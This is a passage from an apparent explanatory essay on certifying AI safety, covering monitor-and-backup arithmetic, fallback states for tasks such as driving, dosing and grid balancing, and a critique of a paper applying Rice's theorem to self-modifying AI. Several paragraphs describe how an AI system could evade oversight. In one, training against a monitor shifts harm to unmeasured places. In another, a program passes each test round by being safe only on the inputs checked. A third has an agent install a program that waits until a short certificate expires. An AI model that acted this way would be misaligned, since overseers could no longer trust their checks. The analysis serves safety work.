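A good backup could greatly reduce the data requirement. Suppose the main model is wrong with a probability of 0.001 per step, but the monitor and backup prevent harm in 99 of 100 such cases. The chance of harm per step falls to 0.00001, which raises the guarantee for 1,000 steps from 37 to 99 per cent. To support these figures, a developer would need about 3,000 ordinary trials and 300 trials in which the model was wrong, instead of 300,000 ordinary trials. (Each figure would have 95 per cent confidence, so the two together would have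 at least 90 per cent.)

But those 300 trials would have to represent the errors that will actually happen, and developers can stage only the ones they have thought of. As with a plant's protection layers, the multiplication also fails if one fault disables both the controller and the monitor, as a stuck level gauge could.

A monitor can't detect an error in something that nobody measures. Suppose a hospital's AI system orders drugs, and a monitor checks stock levels, doses and delivery times. These could all match the model's predictions while one drug slowly damaged patients' kidneys. A monitor may also detect an error too late. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and their effects take 30 days to appear, it will have made about 30,000 decisions before anyone can see the effects of the first.

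A more sensitive monitor gives more false alarms. If it checks every second and gives a false alarm in one check out of 100,000, it will hand control to the backup about six times a week. The owner will be tempted to relax the limits or require several alarms in a row, and either change delays the response to a real error.

Developers can also weaken a monitor by accident during training. If the main AI system is trained with the monitor running and loses reward whenever the backup takes over, training will favour behaviour that keeps the monitored readings normal. Some of that behaviour may be safe, but some may just shift the harm to where nobody is measuring.

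### When is there a safe state to fall back on?

Operators can often shut a plant down, but this isn't always safe. A reactor still needs cooling after it stops, and the column in Pascagoula exploded after five weeks out of service. The fallbacks available to AI systems vary much more.

| AI system's task | Possible fallback | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program before release | Discard the translation | Delay |
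| Approving refunds | Let people decide | A backlog if there are too few people |
| Driving a car | Pull over and stop | There may be nowhere safe to stop |
| Choosing antibiotic doses | Hand over to a clinician | The infection gets worse if nobody is available |
| Balancing an electricity grid | Switch to a conventional controller | Supply must keep matching demand during the switch |
| Defending a network | Use simpler rules or disconnect it | Attackers may trigger the fallback on purpose |
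| Sending messages to the public | Stop sending | Nobody can make people forget what they have read |

The fallback works best when the system's output takes effect only after a delay. Developers can sometimes arrange a delay, for example by holding messages for an hour or releasing software to a few users first. This is much harder when delay is itself harmful, as in medicine or network defence.

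The fallback also has to be large enough. If an AI system handles 100,000 refund requests a day and a person can handle 100, fully replacing the system would take 1,000 trained people. A company that adopted AI to save money would be unlikely to keep them on the payroll. Clinicians who rarely choose a dose may also get out of practice. A certificate that relies on people to take over should require regular drills, as the NRC requires reactor operators to retrain on simulators.

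### Is lasting certification mathematically impossible?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) raises the more fundamental objection that, however good the model, no algorithm can certify indefinitely that a general AI system will stay safe while it rewrites itself.

The argument builds on Rice's theorem, from 1953. The theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others don't. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to programs that modify themselves. For some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every starting program whether its next version will be as safe as the current one.

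Another of the paper's theorems shows that a program can pass every round of testing without ever being safe. This holds for any scheme that checks a finite set of inputs at each stage and approves the program if all its answers are safe. Suppose a verifier checks inputs 1 to 100 today, 1 to 101 tomorrow, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a program that passes every day because it gives safe answers on exactly the inputs due for checking that day, and unsafe answers on all the others.

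The construction works only if the program matches the list of test inputs. A verifier that picked its inputs secretly and at random would almost certainly catch this program at once, but it could easily miss a program that failed on a single input in a billion. The theorem also applies only to verifiers that observe behaviour. A proof based on a program's code can cover every input, as the proofs about seL4 do.

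Rice's theorem applies to verifiers that read code, but it rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every program. A verifier can instead reject anything it can't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita recognises this option and its drawback, that the AI system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI already accept this drawback.

The paper also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This doesn't follow, because a question that no general method can solve may still have a provable answer in a particular case. For example, if the column's controller rewrites itself every night but a fixed device caps the steam it can use, one short proof shows that no future version will exceed the cap. Developers could also require each new version of a system to be proved safe before the system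 adopts it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting self-modification in such ways can avoid the theorem, but counts it as a loss of generality. If generality is defined that way, the conclusion is close to true by definition.

The paper makes a similar argument about supervision. An AI system able to check a general AI system would have to be just as general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on. Proofs avoid this regress because a small fixed program can check them, as with the barrier certificate. The world model must still match the physical system, but Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether it does.

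The argument largely does not apply to time-limited certificates for bounded tasks. Gumbau Mezquita states that safety is decidable for any one fixed, finite system, though the calculation may be impractically long. The theorems do not rule out a certificate for one frozen version of an AI system that does one task for 24 hours, if the developer finishes the proof before the system starts. A system that started before the verifier finished would run uncertified for a period, which the developer can avoid by waiting.

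Gumbau Mezquita also warns that a short planning horizon leaves out long-term consequences, and the same is true of short certificates. A controller could satisfy a 24-hour certificate for the column and still end the day with the pressure at 1.49 bar and rising. An AI agent could install a program that does nothing until next week. The certificate therefore has to restrict what state the system can leave behind when the certificate expires. This is fairly easy for the column, because the proof can require the controller to finish in the normal operating range, where the next certificate would start. For an agent that has spent the day changing files, moving money and writing to people, someone would have to work out which final states are safe.
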